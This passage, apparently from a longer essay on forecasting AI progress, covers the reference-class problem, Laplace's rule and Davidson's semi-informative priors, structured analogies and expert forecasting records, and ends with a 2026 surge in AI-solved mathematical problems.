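Karger and colleagues asked economists for their reasons and reported that electrification was among them, but did not test whether analogies have this effect. Some economists may have based their forecasts on the history of electrification. Others may have settled on about 2.5% because growth is usually near that, and thought of electricity only when asked to explain. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could ask economists to assume the rapid scenario, give half of them a history of factory electrification and the other half a history of a technology that spread quickly, and compare their growth forecasts. The 69 economists in this survey would be too few to detect anything but a large effect.

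## Choosing the past cases to count: the reference-class problem

To find out how long new technologies usually take to raise productivity, a forecaster would have to look at many besides electricity and decide which to include. The steam engine and the computer seem like obvious choices, but television and penicillin are less clear, and each addition could change the average. Every event belongs to many reference classes, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing one the reference-class problem.

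### Why a probability needs a class

In the 19th century the logician John Venn illustrated the problem with invented figures. Suppose that nine out of ten English people who move to Madeira get sicker there, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis who move there get better. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. His chance of benefiting from the move is at most 10% if his doctor counts English people, but 90% if she counts people with tuberculosis. The two figures are compatible with almost any result for English people with tuberculosis, so she would need records of that smaller group. She could narrow the group further by age or occupation. Each step makes the cases more like Smith but leaves fewer of them, until there are no past cases to count.

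Philosophers have usually treated this as a problem for frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some set of cases. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects the other main interpretations of probability, including the subjective one, on which a probability measures how strongly somebody believes something. Some versions of these interpretations escape the problem, but in his view they give no useful guidance about what probability anyone should adopt. He concludes that a probability always involves both an event and a condition:

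P(event | condition)

Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and neither is more truly his chance. Likewise, nobody can give a probability that AI will do nearly all remote work by 2036 without adding a condition, such as "given the record of earlier general-purpose technologies". Hájek accepts that this leaves a practical problem, because the doctor still has to decide which condition to act on.

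Treating probabilities as personal degrees of belief doesn't help the doctor, because she would still have to decide which objective facts about Smith should shape her belief. Devanesan (2023) makes this point in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, in reply to a proposal to interpret medical probabilities this way.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* that the problem is easier for someone who makes many predictions at once. A hospital that predicts recovery for 100,000 patients can check whether its predictions are right on average for English patients, for tuberculosis patients and for English patients with tuberculosis, and adjust them where they are not. But statistics alone can't settle an individual case, such as whether and when AI will first take over remote work.

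The wording of a question can suggest a reference class without anyone choosing it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both questions asked when machines could do the work, not when employers would adopt them, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the 69-year gap. Perhaps the first question made researchers think of progress in computer science and the second of the history of jobs.

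### Hanson and Yudkowsky on earlier jumps in growth

Forecasters distinguish the outside view, which relies on the record of similar cases, from the inside view, which relies on the details of the case itself. When Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated self-improving AI in 2008, Hanson sought an outside view by looking for earlier events that had changed the world as much as advanced AI might. He found them in the long history of economic growth.

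| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 225,000 years | – |
| Farming | About 900 years | 250-fold |
| Industry | About 15 years | 60-fold |

Another jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson therefore took the possibility of extremely fast growth seriously. But he expected many firms and countries to share in it, as they had in the industrial revolution, whereas Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might leave everyone else far behind.

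Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when the new case is like the old ones in the ways that matter. A university can use previous students' records to predict when its next student will finish a dissertation, because that student will have much the same habits and obstacles. Farming and industry don't resemble each other that closely, and Yudkowsky thought AI resembled them even less. People with essentially the same brains carried out the transitions to farming and industry, but an AI that redesigned itself would be changing the thing that does the inventing. He thought the resemblance was too weak for us to learn anything from the count. Using the inside view, he claimed only a rough conclusion about the direction of events, with no dates.

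Hanson answered that people should show that a theory works on familiar cases before they apply it to an unfamiliar one. Economists had tested their ideas about growth against a lot of data, while nobody had tested Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improvement against any.

Both criticisms seem right to methodologists in either camp, but they weaken some conclusions more than others. Two jumps are too few to show how often jumps happen or how large they usually are, so Hanson's table can't support a precise growth rate. It does show that growth can speed up 60-fold, since it has done so at least twice. Yudkowsky relied on an even smaller class, the single case of human intelligence rising from that of apes.

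Arguments like this can turn into what people on the forum LessWrong call "reference class tennis". One person puts AI in the class of prophecies that the world is about to change completely, nearly all of which were false. The other puts it in the class of tasks that experts thought machines would never master, many of which machines have mastered. They keep replying with new classes that favour their own side, without explaining why each is better than the last. They could stop this by agreeing on a rule for membership before looking at the outcomes, and then counting every case that satisfies it.

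### Counting sudden jumps in technology

The research group AI Impacts tried to count in this way. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes its search for cases in which a technology suddenly improved much faster than before, which it undertook to help judge whether AI might do the same. The group examined 37 trends and measured each jump in years:

size of jump = sudden improvement / earlier improvement per year

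Grace counts ten events that clearly contributed more than a hundred years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and another five that clearly contributed between ten and a hundred years' worth.

Explosives are the best-known example. According to Grace (2015), a weight of explosive that could destroy one tree stump in the year 800 could have destroyed just over three in the 1930s. A decade later, the first nuclear weapons raised the number to about 9,000. She put this jump at roughly 6,000 years of progress, and AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* later put it at about 7,000.

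Such figures depend on how one extends the earlier trend. If explosives tripled in power over about 1,130 years and kept improving by the same percentage each century, going from three stumps to the bomb's 9,000 would take about 8,000 years. If they instead kept gaining the same number of stumps each century, the same increase would take about five million years.

The choice of measure matters even more. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the first nuclear weapons were so expensive. For AI, a measure of cost is probably better for predicting effects on jobs, since an employer will replace a worker only when the machine is cheaper. A government worried about a new weapon would care more about the most powerful system anyone could build at any price.

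Measuring jumps in years can also produce odd comparisons, because the number can be large either when the advance was large or when earlier progress was slow. In AI Impacts's (2015) list of the speeds at which armed forces could cross the Atlantic, Columbus's second voyage in 1493, at 5.8 knots, counts as a jump of 1,465 years. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, raised the speed from 288 knots to about 10,000 but counts as only about 500 years, because speeds had been rising quickly before it.

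People also argue about the time period. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a LessWrong post, one participant said that the physics of chain reactions was only part of the reason nuclear weapons arrived so suddenly, since producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the work. Another objected to people who "deliberately pick the time window and the metric" to make history look smooth. The Manhattan Project was gradual when viewed month by month, but the bomb appeared suddenly to a government that knew nothing about the project.

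In a similar argument, someone joked that if people could switch measures at will, the first transatlantic telegraph cable had cut communication delay more than ten-million-fold as soon as it was turned on. That is about right for a single electrical pulse compared with a ten-day voyage by ship. But the 1858 cable worked so badly that Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President Buchanan took about 16 hours to send, which was only 15 times as fast as the ship.

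AI Impacts' list, with ten events in 37 trends, probably contains more jumps than a random list would, because people had suggested most of the technologies on it for their apparent jumps. A quicker survey of 50 technologies, chosen more or less at random, found 12 with apparently big jumps, and its compiler guessed that only about four would pass a test as strict as AI Impacts'. This selection bias and the lack of a time limit make it a mistake to treat the list's 27% rate as the chance that AI will jump. If the 37 trends covered an average of 200 years each (an invented figure), they would contain 7,400 years of progress and one large jump every 740 years. A single trend would then have about a 1.3% chance of a large jump in any given decade.

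Steven Byrnes, who defended some AI analogies in reply to Barnett, uses past surprises for a more limited purpose. He thinks a very different kind of AI could suddenly overtake language models, perhaps after a small group finds a better method. Critics say somebody would already have found such a method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that potentially very profitable technologies rarely arrive through a sudden breakthrough that people could have made many years earlier. But he points to exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, a redesigned baseball bat that became popular in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

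These cases refute the critics if the critics mean that nobody ever overlooks a valuable idea. But the cases don't show how often that happens, and hardly anyone was trying to redesign the suitcase, whereas thousands of well-paid researchers are trying to improve AI. The nuclear case is more like AI research. Fermi's team split uranium nuclei in 1934 without realising it, and physicists took more than four years to work out what had happened. So even leading experts can miss something important in their own results, though in this case not for long.

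One reader offered Byrnes an argument that doesn't depend on a reference class. Training an AI with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost only about $200,000 at the time, and the reader expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. If researchers need many experiments of that size to find a better method, they can now afford them. The cost of these experiments could matter more than anything forecasters can learn from the class of overlooked inventions, which contains no information about it.

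### Forecasting something that has never happened

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that AI will do nearly all remote work by the end of 2036. This has never happened, so the simplest base rate is zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that it never will. In the 18th century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a method that avoids this problem while considering the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

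Laplace's rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by treating every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the probability that the next trial also fails is:

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This is the fraction one would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. To find the chance of failing several times in a row, the forecaster multiplies the fractions for successive years, and most of the terms cancel. The probability of at least one success in the next *m* years is then:

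*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. That gives 70 years of failure, so the chance of success in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12%. The forecaster could instead start in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest and the current era of AI began. There have been only 14 years of failure since then, so the chance rises to 10/25, or 40%. The two calculations differ only in which years the forecaster counts as attempts.

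Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used the same rule to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Counting 64 years of failure since 1956, he got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He then explained why this figure is unreliable. Laplace's rule assigns a 50% chance of success to the first trial, so in 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Few ambitious research projects succeed that fast. The result also depends on the length of a trial. The chance of success in the first ten years becomes 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

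Davidson's remedy is to choose a more realistic probability for the first year, based on what is known about other difficult projects. He calls the result a "semi-informative prior", a starting probability that uses some evidence but leaves out the details of AI research. If the first-year probability is 1/*N*, the chance of success in the next *m* years becomes:

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case in which *N* is 2. The table applies Davidson's formula to the next ten years.

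| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/50 | 8% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 8% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The starting year makes a large difference only to someone who initially expected quick success. If forecasters thought at the start that AGI would probably take centuries, decades of failure won't surprise them or change their forecast much. Davidson argues that, for the same reason, past failure can't justify great pessimism. Anyone who puts the chance well below 5% must have thought AGI extremely difficult before the research began.

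Starting the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, would reduce the ten-year chance under Laplace's rule to about 0.14%. Davidson replies that a year in the Bronze Age was not an attempt comparable to a year now. When he weights earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounts to only 139 to 220 modern years, and Laplace's rule gives a ten-year chance between 3% and 5%.

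The first-year probability now matters most, and Davidson needs reference classes to choose it. He uses four:

| Reference class | What it suggests for the first year | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300 or 1/50 | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
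| Major technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 or 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The first class includes 11 successful projects that took a median of 75 years. Davidson acknowledges that a list of successes is biased and tries to allow for this in his more cautious estimate. The third class is a check on the method, which would be flawed if it implied that scientists would soon complete many transformative technologies. Davidson has the best data on mathematical conjectures, but gives that class the least weight because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

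He settles on 1/300 without a formula for combining the classes, and calls all his arguments for it fairly weak. He thinks other people could reasonably choose a figure three times higher or lower. Choosing *N* therefore raises the reference-class problem again, though less severely, because extreme answers are easier to rule out.

A trial can also be something other than a year. Epoch AI's guide to the framework, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), describes it as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are repeated attempts with two possible outcomes, like coin tosses. An attempt could be a year, or a certain percentage increase in research effort or computing power. With a first-year probability of 1/300, Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. The last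 two are higher because he expected research and computing to grow quickly, which puts more attempts before 2036. Averaging over the different versions, and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8%, with plausible alternatives from 1% to 18%.

Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%. The estimate falls even though AI systems improved enormously over those five years, because the method counts only whether AGI has arrived and how much effort went into it. It would give the same answer if AI researchers had spent the same resources and made no progress. Davidson is open about this omission, and intended the figure as a starting point for people to revise using evidence about how close AI has come. In 2026 that evidence should probably count for much more than the starting point.

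### Mixing several classes

A forecaster who can't choose one class can use several and take a weighted average:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃

Each *p* is the probability based on one reference class, and each *w* is the weight the forecaster gives that class. The weights add up to 1. The table applies the formula to the question of whether AI will do nearly all remote work by the end of 2036. All its numbers are invented.

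| Reference class | Probability | Ann's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | 10% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Tasks that AI researchers have tried to automate since 2012 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Jumps in economic growth, such as the start of farming | 5% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| **Weighted average** | | **16%** | **34%** |

Ann and Ben agree about the history of all three classes, yet Ben's forecast is twice Ann's. Nearly all of the difference comes from the second class. Every 0.1 of weight Ann moved from electricity to AI tasks would raise her forecast by five percentage points. If she put all her weight on a single class, her forecast could be as low as 5% or as high as 60%, depending on the class.

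The average also doesn't show how far apart the classes' estimates are. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed Davidson's work, was uncomfortable with using a single set of probabilities for this kind of uncertainty. People might give a 50% probability of heads both to a coin known to be fair and to a coin nobody has ever tossed, but they know much more about the first. Ann's 16% is like the 50% for the second coin, because she has little knowledge to base it on. She would tell her readers more by also reporting the range from 5% to 60%.

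Overlapping classes cause another problem. The steam engine was a general-purpose technology and also helped start the industrial jump in growth, so it belongs to two of Ann's classes. She gives those two classes a combined weight of 0.85, and may be counting the same history twice.

Averaging is wrong when the reference classes describe steps that all have to happen, rather than giving alternative estimates of the same event. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capability first exists from its widespread use and its effects on society. The record of AI tasks is mostly about capability, while the record of electricity is mostly about adoption, and AI would need both to do nearly all remote work. If Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be capable enough in time, and a 15% chance that employers would then hand over nearly all the work by 2036, she should multiply the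 two and get 9%. Either of her averages would be higher than that if she used only those two classes and weighted them equally.

### What could justify the weights

Ann could defend her weights by examining causes, as Bartha and Norton would recommend for a single analogy. The slow spread of electricity deserves a lot of weight if it came mainly from the difficulty of reorganising work, and much less if it came from the cost of replacing old factories. She could show this way that one class is more relevant than another, but not whether the right weight is 0.6 or 0.3.

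She could defer to experts, but she would then have to choose weights for them instead. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers know about AI and superforecasters know about forecasting, but nobody has an empirical basis for deciding which expertise matters more for predicting AGI. No forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come true, so neither group has a track record to judge.

Sarma and colleagues also consider historical analogies "of limited value" because AGI would be unprecedented. Yet they cite the electrification of American factories as evidence that decades can pass between a technology's adoption and its effects on productivity. They then warn that software spreads faster and that capable AI might speed up its own adoption. This use of the case seems reasonable because, although AGI may be unprecedented as a whole, companies have adopted new machines many times, and that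 history can inform forecasts of how they will adopt AI.

Results on smaller questions could provide better evidence for the weights. Suppose that in 2021 Ann had used each class to predict whether AI would take over some smaller part of remote work by 2026, and got probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%. If AI then did so, she should multiply each weight by the probability that the class gave to what happened, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

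new weight ∝ old weight × probability given to the result

Ann's weights would change from 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25 to 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10, and her forecast for 2036 would rise from 16% to about 30%. Ben's would rise from 34% to about 50%. They would still disagree, but after several results like this both would be close to 60%. If AI instead failed to take over that part of the work, Ann's forecast would fall to just under 12%.

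Davidson revises his weights in the same way. In one example he starts with equal weights on first-year probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. By 2020, 64 years without AGI have reduced the weight on 1/10 from a third to about 7%, because a probability that high would have made AGI likely long before then. The weight on 1/1,000 rises to 56%. Failure can therefore count strongly against a very optimistic class, but it does little to distinguish between two pessimistic ones.

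The method works only if success on small questions indicates success on the large one. A class of AI tasks might predict benchmark results very well for five years and still be a poor guide to whether employers will let AI run a department. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that forecasters with good records on short, well-defined questions may do badly on long, vague ones. Ann should therefore choose small questions that involve the same obstacles as the large one, including adoption.

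Experts saw the need for such tests by 2020. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked specialists what AI forecasting research should focus on, and 12 of them rated the suggestions. Evaluating forecasts whose outcomes were only partly known was among the highest priorities. Six years later, Sarma and colleagues still recommend forecasting intermediate milestones and comparing influential models' predictions with what happens.

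Officials often can't wait for the results, so Sarma and colleagues advise them to prepare for a range of plausible futures instead of debating precise probabilities. How much the weights matter depends on the decision. If a retraining programme would be worth its cost whenever the chance of near-total automation by 2036 is above 10%, Ann and Ben can both support it without settling their disagreement. If a more expensive programme would be worth its cost only when the chance is above 25%, only Ben would support it.

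## How forecasts built on analogies have performed

Ann and Ben could test their weights by checking how well each reference class predicted smaller events. Researchers have run similar tests on people who forecast conflicts, box-office revenue and world politics, and they can now score some forecasts about AI too. In most of the older tests, people who collected several past cases forecast better than people who relied on unaided judgment or one big idea. But in the AI forecasts scored so far, even skilled forecasters expected far too little progress.

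### Structured analogies

Experts who forecast without a method can do surprisingly badly. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, all about decisions in eight real conflicts. The experts were little more accurate than the novices, and their confident forecasts were no more accurate than their less confident ones. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28% of the 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41% of the 35 low-confidence ones, a gap that could easily be chance.

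People often use analogies when they forecast, but Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, objected that they do so in an unstructured way. They proposed a procedure:

1. An expert lists past cases that resemble the present one.
2. The expert rates how similar each case is.
3. The expert matches the outcome of each past case to one of the possible outcomes of the present one.
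4. An administrator turns these answers into a forecast.

Suppose the question is whether the United States will require a licence to release the most capable AI models by 2031. An expert might give these answers (the ratings are invented):

| Past case | Similarity, out of 10 | What happened | Matching outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption software | 7 | The government restricted exports, then largely gave up around 2000 | No licence |
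| New medicines | 5 | Makers need approval before they can sell them | Licence |
| Nuclear materials | 3 | Owners need a licence | Licence |

If the administrator uses only the most similar case, she forecasts that there will be no licence. If she divides the probability in proportion to the ratings, she forecasts a (5 + 3)/15, or 53%, chance of a licence. She should therefore choose her rule before she sees the answers.

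Unaided experts forecast the eight conflicts correctly 32% of the time, little better than chance. Experts who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% among those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not make the experts' forecasts more accurate.

The experiments included roughly 60 structured forecasts and 100 unaided ones. Even if these were all independent, chance alone would produce a gap of 14 percentage points or more about 8% of the time. The 60% figure needs more caution because experts weren't randomly assigned to have two analogies and direct experience. Those who had both may have done better because they knew more about that kind of conflict. Green also found that a quite different method, in which groups of students acted out the roles of the people in the conflicts, did at least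 as well, with 62% of the resulting forecasts right.

The procedure addresses two of the weaknesses that Gick and Holyoak found in their students. It has experts list several analogies. Being told to look for analogies should help them as the hint helped the students, and listing several should make them less likely to overlook the alternatives to one vivid story. The procedure suits questions about AI regulation fairly well, because governments have dealt with many new technologies and have only a few options. It is much less suitable for forecasting what AI will be able to do, because experts would struggle to list similar cases.

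### Counting more cases

Experts who list analogies from memory tend to list memorable ones. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer tested whether this matters in private equity investing. Forming a reference class worked better than using a few analogies the investor already knew, perhaps because investors remember a company that tripled in value better than those whose value barely changed.

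Lovallo and colleagues also forecast how much money films would make, using a method they call similarity-based forecasting, which Lovallo describes in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*. The researchers collected ratings of how similar a new film was to each of 40 others, and the forecast needed only a poster and a description of one or two lines.

The simplest way to use such ratings is as weights in an average, scaled so that they add up to 1. Suppose three films made $20 million, $50 million and $200 million, and are rated 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for similarity to the new film. The forecast is $42 million. It would be $90 million if all three counted equally, and $20 million if only the most similar one counted.

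Ann and Ben used weights too, but they had no good way to check them. Studios release many films a year and soon learn how much each one earned, so a researcher can quickly test whether similarity ratings improve the forecasts. A forecaster who compares AI with electricity and the printing press has a handful of past cases and may have to wait decades for the result.

### Experts with one big idea

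The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing experts' forecasts of political and economic events. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book, reports that the experts barely did better than random guessing. Open-minded, self-critical experts, whom Tetlock called foxes, consistently did better than those who explained everything with one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs. The hedgehogs predicted too much change.

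Brier scores, where lower is better, heavily penalize forecasters who are confident in one idea and wrong. Someone who gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third scores 0.22, averaged over the outcomes. Someone who puts all the probability on one outcome scores 0 if it happens and 0.67 if it doesn't, and so must be right more than two-thirds of the time to beat the forecaster who assigned equal probabilities.

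Tetlock compared styles of thinking, so his results are only indirect evidence about analogies. But an expert who thinks of AI only as the new electricity, or only as a chain reaction, is much like the experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big idea.

A later tournament provides more direct evidence about reference classes. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the tournament, which IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams estimated the probabilities of hundreds of events, such as a deadly incident in the South China Sea in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, won.

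The project randomly assigned some of its forecasters to training that took at most an hour. They learned, among other things, to look for comparison classes and use their base rates. In all four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than those of the untrained forecasters.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Using comparison classes was the only one with a statistically significant link to better scores. The training also covered political leaders, institutions and norms, but forecasters who used that material were no more accurate.

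The project adjusted the scores for the difficulty of each question, so people can't have done well just by using comparison classes on easy questions. However, forecasters chose when to use comparison classes, and perhaps the best forecasters used them most often. The random assignment shows that the training as a whole worked, but not how much of the benefit came from comparison classes.

Most of these questions were about events between a month and a year away. According to AI Impacts, the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about how well comparison classes work for events that seem very unlikely or have never happened, which include many of the events AI forecasters care about.

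### Scored forecasts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Some were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 questions were known.

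Four of these questions were about progress in AI. Three of them used benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition math problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, which tests how well a system understands long passages. The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened.

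| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the specialists were less surprised. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally could revise that trust as Ann revised her weights. After all four questions, the odds would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. That calculation treats the questions as independent, but all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they amount to one question, the odds are only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

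The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists expect more of technology, which raises their scores when progress is fast and lowers them when it is slow. Over all the questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

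Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. Both methods compare the subject only with its own past. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

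A good record on questions like these may not make someone good at forecasting AI. Tetlock's hedgehogs were less accurate because they predicted too much change, so a forecaster who learned from their mistakes would predict less. But on the four AI questions, the forecasters who expected the least change did worst. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the scores can't be used to decide whether to believe the people who worry about AI or those who don't.

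Some of the remaining questions will be answered in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and specialists at 9%. If he does, the odds shift towards the specialists by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, they shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91). It would take about 26 independent "no" answers at these probabilities to cancel out one "yes".

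### Past technologies as a measuring scale

The institute also runs LEAP, the recurring survey that included a question about a Millennium Prize problem. In LEAP, the institute asked experts to rank AI's impact by 2040 against that of past technologies. The options included a "technology of the year", like the video recorder, a "technology of the century", like electricity or the car, and a "technology of the millennium", like the printing press.

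The median expert expected AI to rank with electricity and the car. On average, the experts gave a 63% chance that it would rank at least that high, including a 32% chance that it would match the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. They gave a 15% chance that it would matter no more than the video recorder. Members of the public gave a 43% chance that AI would rank at least as high as electricity and the car.

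The scale combines the size of AI's impact with a date, and the two are hard to reconcile. The date, 2040, is 18 years after ChatGPT's release. In 1900, 18 years after Edison began to sell electric power, a panel might have ranked electricity quite low because factories had been slow to gain from it. The LEAP experts may expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, or they may have been thinking of AI's eventual importance rather than its effects by 2040. Nobody can tell which from the ranking. People will also have to agree on a criterion before they can measure in 2040 whether AI has become a technology of the century.

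The forecast about the Millennium Prize problems is much easier to score. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the seven problems by 2040. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude models, published a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The formal proof takes up 17 million lines in Lean, according to Pagel (2026) in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*.

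The median forecast of 60% has a Brier score of 0.16. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, for scores of 0.04 or less, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less, for scores of 0.49 or more.

By historical standards, 60% was already high. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture, since the Clay Mathematics Institute listed them in 2000. Counting each problem once for every year it stayed open, that is one solution in about 150 problem-years. At that rate, the chance that anybody would solve another by 2040, with or without AI, was about 45%. Laplace's rule, applied to the 25 years in which AI had solved none, gives a 37% chance that AI would solve one by 2040.

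Yet hardly any of the experts can have expected a solution so soon. If the median expert had spread the 60% evenly over the years to 2040, they would have given a solution by the end of 2026 less than a 10% chance. The Brier score doesn't reflect this, because on a question with a 2040 deadline there is no penalty for expecting the solution in 2039.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them, and then counted how many of the problems had been resolved by mathematicians or AI systems. This ranking has the advantage that it doesn't depend on which problems AI is good at.

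Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. The table's last column applies the old rate of about 1% per problem per year to six months.

| Rank | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Expected at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 0.05 |
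| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 0.4 |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 1.3 |

For the top 100, a forecaster who trusted the old rate would have expected about half a solution in that time and put the chance of even four, let alone 32, at only about 1 in 500.

In the top 300, Binder found that explicit counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single case, made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. This gives little support to the view, held by some people in the summer of 2026, that language models were especially good at finding counterexamples. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share for the results OpenAI released on 372 open problems in October 2026, of which 78, or 21%, were counterexamples.

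The size of the jump depends on the list of problems used. Pagel used Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems and counted about three solutions a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. That is a fourfold increase, compared with roughly sixtyfold for Binder's top 100, partly because Pagel's 2026 figure includes the months before the surge. *Q* (2026), a note on how far AI has sped up discovery, used lists that mathematicians had made before the surge, including David Hilbert's. In August it still described acceleration in mathematics as likely but hard to benchmark.

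Forecasters who now replace the old rate with the new one could make the opposite mistake. OpenAI's model got results on only 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given, and Leech and colleagues report that about a quarter of those results covered only special cases. If the 68 problems left in Binder's top 100 were no harder than the other 32, about 22 of them would be resolved in another six months at the same rate. But AI companies have probably tried many of the 68 already, and the ones they failed to solve are likely to be harder.

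### Did base rates fail, or only the classes?

The old rate of 1% a year was a good guide for half a century. It held for both famous and less famous problems, which is more regularity than most reference classes have. Then it failed badly within months. A sceptic could take this as proof that nobody should forecast AI from past frequencies.

It helps to ask what produced the old rate. The number of problems solved in a year is roughly

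problems solved = serious attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

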